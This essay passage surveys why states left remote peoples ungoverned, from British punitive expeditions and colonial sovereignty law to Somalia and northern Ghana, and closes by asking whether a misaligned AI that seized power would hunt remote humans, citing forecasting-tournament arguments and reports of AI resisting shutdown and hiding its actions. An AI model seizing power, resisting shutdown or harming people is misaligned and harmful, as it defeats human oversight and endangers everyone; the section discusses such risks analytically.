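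A lull followed, but raids had begun again by 1882. Robert Reid, a former governor of the province, compiled the later correspondence in *History of the Frontier Areas Bordering on Assam* (1942). In February 1888 raiders killed a British lieutenant, John Stewart, and three of his soldiers while they were surveying. D. R. Lyall, the commissioner at Chittagong, asked for an expedition. He wrote that he could not stop raids through such thick forest even with ten times his force, that the guards deterred raids mainly by reminding people of the last expedition, and that the people he blamed now thought themselves out of reach.

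The Government of India refused, partly because it had not yet secured the neighbouring districts of Burma. It refused again in November. On 13 December raiders killed a local ruler, Pakuma Rani, and 21 men in a village inside British territory, and within a week the government had changed its mind.

By then Edgar's main objection to annexation no longer applied. Britain had conquered Upper Burma in 1885, so its territory now surrounded the hills and there was no unknown frontier beyond them to defend. The lieutenant-governor of Bengal complained of paying more and more for lines of guards that didn't protect anyone. He proposed to build roads through the hills and replace the guards with one strong central post.

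Early in 1889 about 1,150 men marched in, burned two villages and left a garrison. Meanwhile another party of Lushais had burned 24 villages in the Chengri valley, killing 101 people and taking 91 captive. The next winter some 3,400 men set out from Chittagong, and other forces came from Assam and Burma. They met almost no resistance, but many fell ill, and the army had to invalid out more than 900.

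This time the troops stayed and officials began to demand taxes and labour. The western Lushais rose in September 1890 and killed Captain Browne, the officer in charge of the northern hills. By the end of the year British forces had destroyed every village they held responsible.

Roy (2022), in *Small Wars and Pacification in the British Empire*, argues that the British subdued the Lushais with repeated but moderate force, followed by roads, schools and jobs. The roads and schools may help explain why British rule lasted. But "moderate" poorly describes the early use of force, since Sen writes that the officer who hunted Browne's killers left a trail of burning villages and fields.

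### Somaliland, 1900 to 1920

Britain made northern Somaliland a protectorate in the 1880s, largely because its garrison at Aden, across the gulf, bought meat there. Britain had little use for the dry interior. From 1899 Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, a religious leader, gathered followers known as Dervishes and fought the British, the Ethiopians and the Somali clans under British protection.

Britain sent several expeditions against Hassan between 1900 and 1904. The Dervishes wiped out a detachment of about 200 men at Gumburu in April 1903. A larger British force beat them at Jidballi the following January, but he escaped and rebuilt his following. In 1910 the British withdrew from the interior to the coast, as one would expect of a government losing money on poor land.

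The withdrawal left the protected clans to fight Hassan and one another, and the disorder soon led the British to return inland with a small camel force. On 9 August 1913, 110 of its men met more than 2,000 Dervishes at Dul Madoba. Thirty-five of the force were killed, including its commander, Richard Corfield.

In January 1920 the British attacked with twelve aircraft, the Somaliland Camel Corps and a battalion of the King's African Rifles. The aircraft bombed Hassan's camps and forts while the ground troops closed in, and the movement collapsed in three weeks. Hassan fled to Ethiopia and died within about a year. This last operation cost about £77,000. Over two decades, the war killed about 660 people on the British side and about 4,000 Dervishes.

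Aircraft made the final attack much cheaper and quicker than the earlier ones. But Hassan had also built large stone forts since 1904, which made him easier to find and, like the walled towns of Palmares, gave attackers a fixed target.

The British destroyed Hassan's forts in three weeks, but the protectorate still cost the Colonial Office more than it brought in. In 1922 the government tried to impose a heavy tax on the town of Burao to pay for the town's administration. The townspeople revolted, and a British officer, Captain Allan Gibb, died in the fighting. Aircraft bombed the town, but the government gave up the tax because enforcing it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

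### What these wars mean for Herbst's argument

If V consisted only of revenue, we would expect Britain to have ignored the Black Mountain and the Somali interior. Herbst's reasoning still holds if V also includes safety. He already accepts this for Europe, where he follows Tilly in explaining why kings held frontiers at a loss. Including safety also explains why the troops usually went home, since an occasional expedition cost less than keeping officials and police there.

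However, Herbst's argument predicts only that a ruler will not govern poor peoples. He may still attack them, so their poverty protects them much less than the argument seems to imply. Poverty could even make an attack worse, because the attacker gives up no future taxes by burning the crops, as in Chamberlain's case.

Once V includes safety, any expedition can be explained afterwards by saying that it must have protected something, so what officials wrote beforehand is better evidence. Lyall reported in 1888 that tolls from the Chittagong hills would be at least 39,000 rupees lower than five years earlier. He thought this loss alone justified an expedition, but said he was asking for one on "far higher grounds". He argued that the government had a duty to protect people inside its border, and he expected worse raids if it did nothing. His superiors evidently weighed the threat against their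 other commitments, since they turned him down twice before the December raid.

### Being harmless and being thought harmless

Officials had no reason to send an expedition against a people who never raided, and this protected some peoples for a long time. The eastern Lushais gave no trouble after 1872, and the British left them alone for almost twenty years.

The British left the eastern Lushais alone until raids by neighbouring tribes prompted the expedition of 1889–90. Its orders included subjugating tribes "as yet neutral" that now fell within the British sphere. In 1891 an officer toured the eastern hills with 400 soldiers to tell the villages that they would have to pay a house tax. The next year he demanded 100 labourers from a chief named Lalbura, who refused, and the eastern Lushais went to war. The government had already paid for forts and roads to control the raiders, so taxing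 their neighbours cost little more.

Harmless people also depended on officials to recognise them as harmless, and officials often knew very little. Edgar warned in 1871 against hurried reprisals in which troops burned the first village they reached, "possibly an innocent one". After the raid on Pakuma Rani's village, the British took about a year to learn that the attackers came from a chief's family 50 or 60 miles away, whom nobody had suspected. They had better evidence about who killed Lieutenant Stewart. When they opened the grave of a chief named Housata, they found Stewart's gun under the body.

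Officials also made the opposite mistake of trusting people who were about to attack them. They had Afridis guarding the Khyber until the rising of 1897. Captain Browne was travelling with only four policemen when the Lushais ambushed him, three months after their chiefs had sworn friendship to him. Officials were just as poor at judging whether a people had learned to fear them. The Government of India expected the Black Mountain expedition of 1868 to convince the border tribes that they could not escape punishment, but twenty years later it called the effects "very transitory".

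People who used force only to keep strangers out were in the hardest position. When the Sentinelese killed John Allen Chau in 2018, the Indian government treated them as no danger to anyone who stayed away. British officials on the frontier had treated similar killings as attacks on the state. The killing of two customs officers who had been surveying near the border without permission led to the first Black Mountain expedition. In 1888, people on the same mountain killed two British officers and four Indian soldiers from another survey party, which was there against standing orders, and the colonial government sent nearly 10,000 troops.

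## Claims on maps and the duty to occupy

In 1894 the Mahsuds attacked a party marking the border that Britain and Afghanistan had agreed on the year before. The Afghan ruler had promised not to interfere on the British side, so Britain could keep him out of the Mahsuds' hills without governing them. Part of the value of controlling a place is keeping rivals out, so agreements like this reduced what a ruler gained by entering marginal land.

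This time, write p for the yearly chance that a rival takes a district if the ruler leaves it ungoverned, and D for what losing it would cost him. As before, v is the yearly yield and h the yearly cost of holding the place. If governing the district keeps the rival out, and leaving aside the cost of conquest, it is worthwhile when

(v − h) + p × D > 0.

Suppose a district yields 100 a year, costs 130 to govern, and would be a loss of 200 if a rival took it. The ruler should govern it only if the chance of a rival taking it otherwise is above 15 percent. If his rivals respect claims, that chance might be 1 percent, and he should stay away. If a rival is already preparing an expedition, it might be 50 percent, and governing leaves him 70 better off, even though the district is just as poor and his army is no stronger.

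### Articles 34 and 35 of the Berlin Act

Fourteen states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. They were mainly concerned with trade on the Congo and Niger rivers, but they also agreed on rules for new claims to African land.

Article 34 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* required a power that took new land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. Article 35 required the powers to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and any agreed freedom of trade and transit. Effective occupation is the legal term for the requirement that a state exercise real authority in territory it claims.

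These duties were light enough that a government could arguably protect existing rights and trade with a customs post and a few police, without administering the villages behind them. Article 35 mentions only occupied regions, while Article 34 also mentions protectorates. A power could therefore argue that it had to announce a protectorate but did not have to establish any authority there.

Both articles applied only to the coast, most of which Europeans had already claimed. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* explains that European powers later claimed land in the interior without showing that they occupied it. At the conference, Germany, a newcomer to Africa, had argued that a power should have no legal right to land it did not effectively control, but France opposed the proposal. A strict rule would have helped Germany by weakening other powers' older claims.

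The Act also reduced what a power stood to lose if a rival took the Congo basin. Its first five articles opened trade there to all nations, banned import duties for at least twenty years and forbade monopolies. Merchants could in principle sell goods on the Congo no matter who owned it, so their governments had less reason to own it. King Leopold's officials later broke the rule against monopolies.

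### How little control the courts required

Three rulings show how much authority judges expected a state to exercise over remote land. They came too late to guide the partition of Africa, but all dealt with claims from the nineteenth century or earlier.

*The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1928) decided who owned a small inhabited island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed it through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898 and whose sailors had probably sighted the island in the sixteenth century. The arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, awarded it to the Netherlands, holding that the peaceful and continuous display of authority outweighed discovery.

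The Dutch had displayed little authority. They taxed 88 islanders one florin each and gave the headman a coat of arms in 1896. The Dutch official who visited in 1895 believed he was the first colonial official to do so. Huber thought nobody could expect frequent acts of government on such a small and distant island. He added that if neighbouring states agreed on a border through a barely explored interior, each could keep the other out even if it hardly governed its own side.

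France did even less to acquire Clipperton, an uninhabited atoll more than 1,000 kilometres off Mexico. In November 1858 a French lieutenant proclaimed sovereignty from a merchant ship half a mile offshore, and his party departed without leaving a flag or any other sign. Mexico later claimed the atoll, arguing that Spain had discovered it, but in 1931 the arbitrator, King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy, ruled for France.

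In his award, published as *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1933), the king held that a state can take possession of completely uninhabited land simply by appearing there, if nobody disputes its control. He found that France had not lost the atoll through neglect, because France had never intended to give it up. The Berlin Act did not apply, since it came after France's claim, concerned only African coasts and did not bind Mexico.

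The third dispute began in July 1931, when Norway announced that it had occupied part of Greenland's east coast. Denmark claimed the whole island. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Denmark already had sovereignty there and that Norway's occupation was therefore invalid.

No European landed on the disputed stretch of Greenland's east coast until 1822, and Denmark had no colony on that coast until 1894. Denmark relied largely on paperwork, including laws that applied to Greenland in general, treaties that excluded Greenland, and a trading concession it had granted on the east coast in 1863. The judges looked for an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. They noted that earlier tribunals had often accepted "very little in the way of the actual exercise of sovereign rights" if the other state had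 no better claim, especially in thinly populated country.

The same judgment gave little legal weight to the inhabitants' resistance. Norway argued that its medieval kings had lost Greenland when the Norse settlements disappeared, perhaps because the Inuit had destroyed them. The judges doubted that the Inuit had done so, and held that conquest could end sovereignty only through a war between states. By that reasoning, a people could drive out all of a state's officials and live independently for generations while their land still legally belonged to that state.

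### Britain's 1890 ultimatum to Portugal

A claim on a map was secure only while rivals accepted it. Portugal had long held parts of the coasts of Angola and Mozambique, and in 1886 it produced a map claiming the land between them, which was coloured pink. The area included much of present-day Zambia, Zimbabwe and Malawi. Many African peoples lived there under their own rulers, and Portugal governed almost none of them.

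Britain objected in 1887. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, argued that Portugal could not claim land it did not occupy, although the Berlin Act required occupation only on the coast. Portugal then sent expeditions inland, and in 1889 one of them fought the Kololo in the Shire valley, south of Lake Malawi. Scottish missionaries and traders had settled nearby. On 11 January 1890 Salisbury demanded that Portugal withdraw its forces from the Shire country and from Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe. Portugal could not risk a war with Britain and gave way.

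Britain had shown little interest in governing the Shire highlands, though the missionaries had asked for protection. A British consul declared a protectorate there only in September 1889, as the Portuguese approached. The Treasury was so reluctant to pay for it that Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company later contributed £10,000 a year towards the administration. In September 1890 the company's column of settlers and police raised the British flag in Mashonaland.

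Rivalry with Portugal only partly explains the advance into Mashonaland, because Rhodes also hoped to find gold there. It explains more in the Shire highlands, which had no gold and were hardly richer or easier to reach in 1889 than a few years before.

Portugal had neglected the interior for centuries, yet it got troops to the Shire within three years of Britain's objection. It retreated because it was too weak to fight Britain, so the retreat is little evidence of whether it could have governed the people who lived there.

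Rivals had the same effect in two of the places that courts later ruled on. Mexico had not exercised authority over Clipperton before 1897, when it sent a gunboat because of a false report that Britain wanted the barren atoll. The Mexicans found three men collecting guano for a San Francisco company, replaced their American flag with a Mexican one, and left after two days.

In 1930 and 1931 Norway and Denmark competed for the east coast of Greenland, which had interested hardly anyone except hunters and explorers. Norway gave some of its citizens police powers over Norwegian hunting stations there in the summer of 1930. The following March Denmark announced that it would police everyone in the area, in connection with a three-year scientific expedition that Norway suspected was a step towards colonisation. That June Norwegian hunters raised their flag on the coast. Their government called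 this a private act on 1 July and adopted it as official policy nine days later.

### Herbst's argument about borders

Herbst argued that low population density made much of Africa expensive to govern. Herbst (1989), in *The creation and maintenance of national boundaries in Africa*, adds an explanation of how governments could leave so much land ungoverned without losing it. He notes that nearly everyone agrees Africa's borders are arbitrary, yet most have hardly changed since Europeans drew them in the late nineteenth century. He thinks colonial powers and later African governments kept these borders because they suited a thinly settled continent with many different peoples.

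A government that controls its capital but not its frontier is vulnerable to any neighbour that sends troops across. Two neighbours with equally weak frontiers are safer if they agree to respect the existing border. Each can then leave its remote districts almost unguarded and spend the money elsewhere. In *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, Herbst calls these borders perhaps the "critical foundation" on which leaders built their states. He also describes rules on citizenship and currency exchange as barriers against outside pressure. A government can administer much of this from its capital and ports.

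African governments kept the arrangement after independence. The 1963 Charter of the Organisation of African Unity required members to respect each other's territorial integrity. Foucher (2019) notes that a later conference cited this clause when it addressed the borders that existed at independence. In the early 1990s the Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui predicted that most African states would change shape over the following century. More than thirty years later, Noema's *The Surprising Durability Of Africa’s Colonial Borders* finds this has happened almost nowhere. South Sudan, independent since 2011, is the clearest exception.

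The borders were somewhat less arbitrary than Herbst's paradox implies. *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, which draws on treaties and diplomatic histories, finds that older political frontiers directly affected 62 percent of the borders between pairs of countries. European negotiators therefore often had to take account of African states. But peoples without states, including those in many refuges, had no such frontiers for negotiators to follow.

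### Why weak states survived

Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, point out that stronger neighbours or rebels had not broken up any of black Africa's forty-odd states, though their governments were often very weak. If states had to control their territory to survive, the weakest should have been broken up. Between 1958 and the summer of 1981, soldiers carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 of these countries. At various times the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had lost control of important parts of their territory.

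Jackson and Rosberg explain this by distinguishing two kinds of statehood. A government has empirical statehood if it actually controls its territory and people. It has juridical statehood if other states recognise it as sovereign, whether or not it has control. Political scientists had followed the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state by its monopoly of force. By that definition Chad had sometimes stopped being a state, but other governments kept treating it as one.

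By contrast, the breakaway states Katanga, in the Congo, and Biafra, in Nigeria, controlled large territories for a time but never secured a lasting place among recognised states. Lack of recognition does not fully explain their defeat, since Nigeria fought a war from 1967 to 1970 to recover Biafra. The war also suggests that a rival inside the country could have the same effect as a foreign one. A government might tolerate a district that only ignored it, but had much more to lose if the district set up a government of its own.

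Jackson and Rosberg show why governments could neglect remote districts and survive, but not that they did so by choice. They describe African governments as having less money, fewer staff and less equipment, relative to their territory and population, than governments in Asia or the West. Many of these governments may have wanted to do more but lacked the means.

If a government sent no officials into an uncontested interior, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't. When rivals respected its claim, it could stay away without losing anything to them, so it had little reason to find out how much it could do. Contested land provides better evidence, because a government there had to act or risk losing its claim. Portugal and Denmark both did more in places they had long neglected when a rival appeared.

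### Whether governments made these rules because they were weak

Governments may have agreed to undemanding rules because they could not have met stricter ones. If so, the rules are not evidence of choice. Herbst himself writes that African rulers created their state system to help with their difficulties in exercising authority. Bolt (2016) notes in *The Partitioning of Africa* that African societies kept European invaders out until well into the second half of the nineteenth century. Before then, Europeans could not have occupied most of the interior whatever rules they adopted.

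The objection is weaker for the main colonial powers after 1885. By then the technological changes Bolt describes had shifted the balance in their favour, and Britain could pay for a railway to Lake Victoria. Governing every district would have been extremely expensive, but these governments could have occupied much more than they did. They accepted one another's claims partly because this saved them the expense of occupation.

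The argument that states could not reach refuges is much stronger for African governments after independence, which inherited few officials and little money. Respect for borders may also have kept them weak, because a government that never has to defend its frontier has less reason to build up a tax system than Europe's warring kings had. If one government saves money by not building one, later governments may be unable to govern the frontier even if they want to.

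In *The Past and the Future of State Power in Africa*, Herbst (2000) proposes that the United States stop treating governments as sovereign over parts of their countries that they do not physically control. Neglecting a region would then once again put a government's claim to it at risk. If a government lost recognition in such a region and quickly occupied it, this would show that it could have done so earlier, whereas a failed attempt would show that it could not.

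## Whether "ungoverned" land was really left alone

In September 2001, a year after Herbst made that proposal, al-Qaeda attacked the United States from a base in Afghanistan. American officials then began to treat places where the recognised government had little or no control as a danger in themselves, and called them ungoverned spaces or ungoverned territories. The term suggests that nobody was in charge. If other people were in charge, or if governments changed these places from a distance, it may be misleading to ask why states left refuges alone.

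### RAND's study of ungoverned territories

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most developed version of the idea in *Ungoverned Territories* (2007), which Angel Rabasa and seven colleagues wrote for the US Air Force. The report says that before 2001 American security officials ignored such places unless they caused trouble for the United States, as the coca-growing parts of South America did in the 1990s.

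Rabasa and colleagues scored eight regions, including the Pakistani-Afghan border and the Guatemalan-Mexican border, from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on two sets of indicators.

| What makes a place ungoverned | What makes it useful to militants |
|---|---|
| Few state institutions or roads, a large informal economy, and people who resist the state | Transport, communications and ways to move money |
| Armed groups, criminal networks and easy access to weapons | Local sources of income |
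| Borders the state does not control | Extremist groups, sympathetic customs, existing violence, and charities or criminals that militants can use |
| Interference by other states | The chance to go unnoticed |

They argued that terrorists could prepare devastating attacks from the most remote and neglected regions. But their second set of indicators implies that the emptiest places make poor bases, since militants also need roads, telephones and some way to receive money. A roadless mountain valley would score high on several indicators in the first set and low on several in the second.

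The evidence that ungoverned places shelter militants is also weaker than it looks. The official commission on the 2001 attacks had already identified four of the eight regions as sanctuaries, and Rabasa and colleagues did not compare the eight with firmly governed regions. Afghanistan fits the theory badly, because the Taliban ruled most of the country in 2001 and protected al-Qaeda. Most of Africa's remote countryside has no powerful rebels. *The Politics of State Scarcity* (Nathan 2023) uses conflict records for 2015 to 2020 and reports no rebel activity in 25 of 46 sub-Saharan countries. In the median country with rebels, they were active in only 17 percent of districts.

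The study is more useful on why governments are absent. RAND calls governance contested where local forces fight to set up their own authority or to protect illegal business. Governance is incomplete where the government lacks the money and competence to rule. It is abdicated where the government has given up, either because it thinks nothing cost-effective can be done or because it feels little affinity with the minorities who live there. These last two categories roughly correspond to states that could not reach a refuge and states that chose not to. Slater and Kim's standoffish states would mostly count as cases of abdicated governance.

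RAND recommended military aid for contested regions, help building institutions for incomplete ones, and development money to persuade governments to return to those they had abdicated. A wrong diagnosis could waste the aid, for example by training officials for a government that does not want to send them there. Yet Rabasa and colleagues use the North Caucasus, in southern Russia, to illustrate all three categories. Different parts of the region may need different explanations, but the example also suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart.

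Calling the Pakistani-Afghan border incomplete understates how deliberate its form of government was. The region includes Waziristan, where the British paid the Mahsuds for good behaviour instead of governing them. Pakistan inherited the frontier in 1947 and kept its tribal areas under a separate colonial-era law until 2018. It may have lacked the means to govern them closely, but the law also provided for not doing so.

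### Who governed instead

Rabasa and colleagues accepted that these territories were not "devoid of governance", but described the authorities there as having no connection with the state's formal institutions. Clunan and Trinkunas object to the term "ungoverned" in their 2010 edited collection, *Ungoverned Spaces*. The book covers clan and tribal government in Waziristan and long-lasting insurgencies in Colombia, as well as the internet and global finance, where states share authority with others even though there is no remote territory to control.

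According to *Ungoverned Space, Fragile States, and Global Threats*, Anne Clunan objects that calling a place ungoverned passes judgement on how people govern it and hides whatever authority exists there. She also denies that such places always result from a state's incapacity.

Her criticism applies to many historical refuges. The Maroons of Jamaica and Suriname lived outside colonial rule but had governments of their own. Their chiefs signed treaties that obliged their people to return runaways, and colonial officials would have had little reason to sign unless they believed the chiefs could make their followers comply.

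### Somalia after 1991

Somalia is a harder test because its whole central government collapsed. Rebels overthrew the dictator Siad Barre in 1991, and rival militias then fought over the country. *Governance without Government in Somalia* (Menkhaus 2006) examines the local arrangements people made without a state.

Somali clan elders settled many disputes under customary law. If someone killed a man from another clan, the killer's relatives owed the victim's relatives compensation, traditionally 100 camels. If 400 households shared the payment, each owed the value of a quarter of a camel, so they had a reason to restrain a violent neighbour. Islamic courts judged crimes and commercial disputes, and merchants hired guards for their goods. *Devolutionary Politics in Somalia* (Hoisington, 2012) also describes alliances between clans, regional groupings and business partnerships. In the north-west,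 Somaliland declared independence and built a government with elections and a house of elders, although other states did not recognise it.

Menkhaus also describes a shift "from warlord to landlord", in which some of the people who had profited from disorder came to want security. A militia leader who had grown rich from looting might buy houses and shops, and would then want safe streets and tenants who could pay rent. But he might still oppose a new central government, since it could tax his property or take it away. Somalis with no militia also had reasons to be wary of a new central government. Stremlau (2019), in *Governance Without Government in the Somali Territories*, describes Barre's state as predatory to much of society and considers whether some people preferred to have no state.

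Local order did not produce a national government in Somalia. Shortly before the country's official transition ended in August 2012, Menkhaus (2012) predicted in *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance* that the new government would control much of the capital, Mogadishu, but little else. Strongmen, clan militias, self-declared regional states and the jihadist group al-Shabab held most of the rest of the country. Most communities had to provide their own security, law and market rules. About 73 percent of Somalis were under 30 and had known hardly any other political order.

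Menkhaus argues that foreign plans to rebuild the state generally did not account for these arrangements. He discusses an alternative, the "mediated state", in which a weak government negotiates with existing local authorities for access to their areas. This resembles indirect rule, except that the government may be weaker than the people it negotiates with. He sees both possibilities and considerable problems in it.

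This kind of order can leave members of small or weak clans unprotected, because compensation depends on having relatives strong enough to demand it. It can also be violent. Al-Shabab, which collected taxes and ran courts, also carried out public executions. Such order may not last, either. In 2006 an alliance of Islamic courts brought most of Mogadishu under one authority for the first time in fifteen years, but Ethiopia's army drove it out that December. Many Somalis had good reason to want a better government, even though Menkhaus is right that they were not living without one.

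Mali offers some support for both RAND and its critics. Nathan counts the militant-held areas of rural Mali among the unusual hinterlands where private groups have resources that rival the state's. In September 2025 JNIM, a militant group allied with al-Qaeda, began attacking fuel convoys bound for Mali's capital, Bamako. The resulting shortages led the government to close schools for two weeks that autumn. As RAND would expect, fighters used a thinly governed countryside to threaten people far outside it. But JNIM also taxed villagers and settled disputes, so the countryside was not ungoverned in the sense Clunan criticises.

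### How a scarce state changed northern Ghana

Nathan focuses mainly on poor regions where no armed group has replaced the state. His book *The Scarce State* (2023) is about northern Ghana, a mostly flat savannah the size of Virginia with 17 percent of the country's people. Britain took it more to keep other European powers out than for its economic value. The 1921 census counted 27 British officers there. In 1945, more than 87 percent of its towns and villages were still over 10 kilometres' walk from a police post or government office. Residents of the far north-west called their area "overseas" and joked that they were "going to Ghana" when they travelled south.

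Nathan argues that the few actions of such a distant government had large effects because it did so little else. He calls a state scarce if it has few officials in a region but controls resources worth far more than anything in the local economy. Suppose schooling adds 100 a year to a family's income. In a village where families earn 50, the only family with a school place becomes three times as rich as its neighbours. In a town where families earn 500, the same schooling makes a family only 20 percent richer, and others soon catch up if the government keeps opening schools.

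About two-thirds of northerners belonged to peoples with no authority above the extended family. From 1902, British officials appointed chiefs for many of these peoples, often choosing arbitrarily which families the chiefs came from.

The government then built a small number of schools. The north had 17 primary schools in 1945 and 216 in 1960, when fewer than 6 percent of communities had one. MIT News' *Government's invisible hand in developing countries* reports that in 1954 the north had 20 percent of the population and 3 percent of the elementary schools, or about an eighth as many per head as the rest of the country. Chiefs lobbied for schools and influenced who could enrol, so their own children were often the first to attend.

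In 1979 Ghana's government gave chiefs legal ownership of land, although in most northern ethnic groups earth priests had controlled it in practice. The state was then close to its weakest and could not fully enforce the change. Even so, the law made chieftaincy more valuable and took legal rights from peoples who had no recognised chiefs.

Nathan uses a colonial border to separate the effect of these chiefs from older differences between peoples. From 1899 to 1914, about a quarter of what is now northern Ghana belonged to German Togoland, and British officials called the border "arbitrary". Almost all the peoples on the British side that had no chiefs received them, while similar peoples on the German side did not. Britain later placed the latter under neighbouring groups.

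A century later, Nathan finds substantially more economic inequality within the communities whose chiefs the British had invented. The families of early colonial chiefs have dominated elected office since 1951. In Lawra, one family provided a chief for most of the colonial period, the area's first member of parliament in 1954, and another who was deputy roads minister in 2020. The Konkomba, the largest group the British left without recognised chiefs, have begun creating their own to secure land and government attention. Conflict between groups with and without recognised chiefs became seriously violent in the 1980s and 1990s.

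The border is good evidence, but the two sides had different governments for fifteen years, and chiefs may not have been the only lasting difference. *The Scarce State* (2024), a journal review of the book, asks whether the theory also applies when a state takes resources instead of giving them out. This limits what the theory can explain about refuges, because many northern Ghanaians wanted more schools and clinics, whereas people in James Scott's hills were trying to escape taxes and forced labour.

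Nathan still gives strong reasons not to measure a state's influence by its number of officials. In *Scarce states are not always weak states*, he also warns researchers not to treat thinly governed places as examples of what society would look like without a state. A researcher visiting Lawra today might mistake its chieftaincy, which the government created, for an old institution that a weak government had failed to displace.

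Nathan favours choice as the explanation for why the state stayed scarce in northern Ghana. Governments saw little wealth or political threat there, so they spent little on ruling it. They were far more active in southern Ghana, which had cocoa and gold. This supports the view that governments neglected the north because it offered them little, but the south was also closer to the capital and the ports, so it was probably easier to govern too.

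### Boone on bargains with local elites

Catherine Boone, another political scientist, thinks explanations based on distance and density leave out the people a ruler has to deal with. In *Political Topographies of the African State* (2003), she argues that bargaining between the centre and regional elites shaped how governments ruled each region. A ruler might share power with a useful ally, try to weaken a rival, or leave a district to local leaders, depending partly on how strong those leaders were and what they needed from the government.

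Boone (2012), in *Territorial Politics and the Reach of the State*, accepts that governments have less reason to expand their presence in remote, sparsely populated and poor regions. French colonial officials distinguished *l'Afrique utile* (useful Africa) from *l'Afrique inutile* (useless Africa), their term for land that cost more to administer than it produced.

In *State building in the African countryside* she compares Senegal's groundnut region, southern Côte d'Ivoire and southern Ghana. All three grew valuable export crops, so the value explanation predicts an active government in each, but it doesn't explain why the governments ruled so differently. In Senegal, rulers let some of the crop wealth collect in provincial cities under powerful political allies. In Côte d'Ivoire, they brought the proceeds to the centre for the president to distribute. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah split the Ashanti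 Region in two to weaken his opponents there and strengthen his allies in the new region.

Boone also discusses northern Ghana, where leaders after independence delegated power to local elites. According to Nathan, she shows that African governments often kept a much smaller presence in such regions than they could have. This is direct evidence of choice, which average density would not reveal.

But Nathan's findings complicate her explanation. If a government appoints chiefs so that it can stay away, and their families then grow powerful, the families' power is partly a result of the government's absence and can't fully explain it. A bargain also doesn't prove that the ruler had a free choice. As with the Maroon treaties, he may have bargained because defeating the local leaders would have been too hard.

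### Four meanings of "left alone"

A historian who writes that a state left a people alone may mean that it did not tax, administer, visit or harm them. Most peoples who avoided one of these still experienced at least one of the others.

| Meaning | Example | What outsiders did anyway | Main reason for the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed | The Mahsuds before 1914 | British troops burned their villages and crops | Taxes would not have paid for government |
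| Unadministered | The Ndyuka after 1760 | The colony required them to return runaways and posted a soldier among them | A treaty cost less than more war |
| Unvisited | The Sentinelese since official landings ended in 2004 | Poachers entered their waters, and a missionary landed | The Indian government prefers to keep its distance |
| Unharmed | The eastern Lushais from 1872 to 1889 | British officials later demanded taxes and labour | They did not raid, and the government wanted little from them |

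Herbst's argument applies best to taxation and administration, which cost a ruler money every year. Whether outsiders visit at all depends more on access, as the deaths on the Niger showed, but a government may also forbid visits to a place it can easily reach.

Of the four, safety from harm is the one that the cost of governing explains least well, as the punitive expeditions showed. Safety also depends on people with no interest in governing, such as the rubber company's agents on the Putumayo.

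## Whether a hostile AI would spend effort pursuing remote people

States sometimes harmed peoples they had no wish to govern. The main danger from a hostile AI is also that it would kill people rather than govern them. Forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether living far from anything the AI needed would protect people, and many of their arguments resemble the ones about historical refuges.

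A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. In an AI takeover, such an AI seizes effectively all power from humans. Researchers who worry about this expect a very capable AI to gather resources and resist shutdown because both would help it achieve almost any goal, so it could be dangerous even if it didn't hate anyone.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. An AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, though Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own. An AI that took over might kill remote people as a side effect of something else, without having to pursue them.

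### Raccoons, Papua New Guinea and the Sahara

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and 89 experts. They worked in teams and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, which Hadshar quotes in a summary written with the institute.

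Several teams thought an AI would leave remote people alone. One argued that people living tribal lives in places such as Papua New Guinea would pose no threat to an AI, so it would have no rational incentive to hunt them down, just as it would have no reason to exterminate the world's raccoons. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted groups. A third thought that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, a standard example of how a harmless-sounding goal could become dangerous, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material.

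This is the value explanation applied to killing instead of governing. Killing remote people would gain the AI almost nothing, so V is low, and they are scattered over difficult country, so C is high. The comparison with raccoons is weak because people, unlike raccoons, can learn to build computers. The claim that C is high also assumes that an AI would find the Sahara nearly as hard to search as people do.

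### What the forecasters predicted in 2022

The tournament counted a disaster as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, or about one in every 1.6 million. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes a participant in a later study who estimated that more than 7 million people live at subsistence level in the Papua New Guinea countryside. If they were the only people left, an AI would still have to kill more than 99.9 percent of them to reach the threshold. A forecaster could therefore expect an AI to kill nearly everyone and still give extinction a low probability.

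These are the median forecasts from 2022. The last two rows come from a post-tournament survey that only some participants answered. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
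| AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction is about 18 percent of their median estimate for a catastrophe, and for the experts the ratio is 25 percent. Dividing medians is imprecise, but the comparison suggests that the two groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would kill almost everyone.

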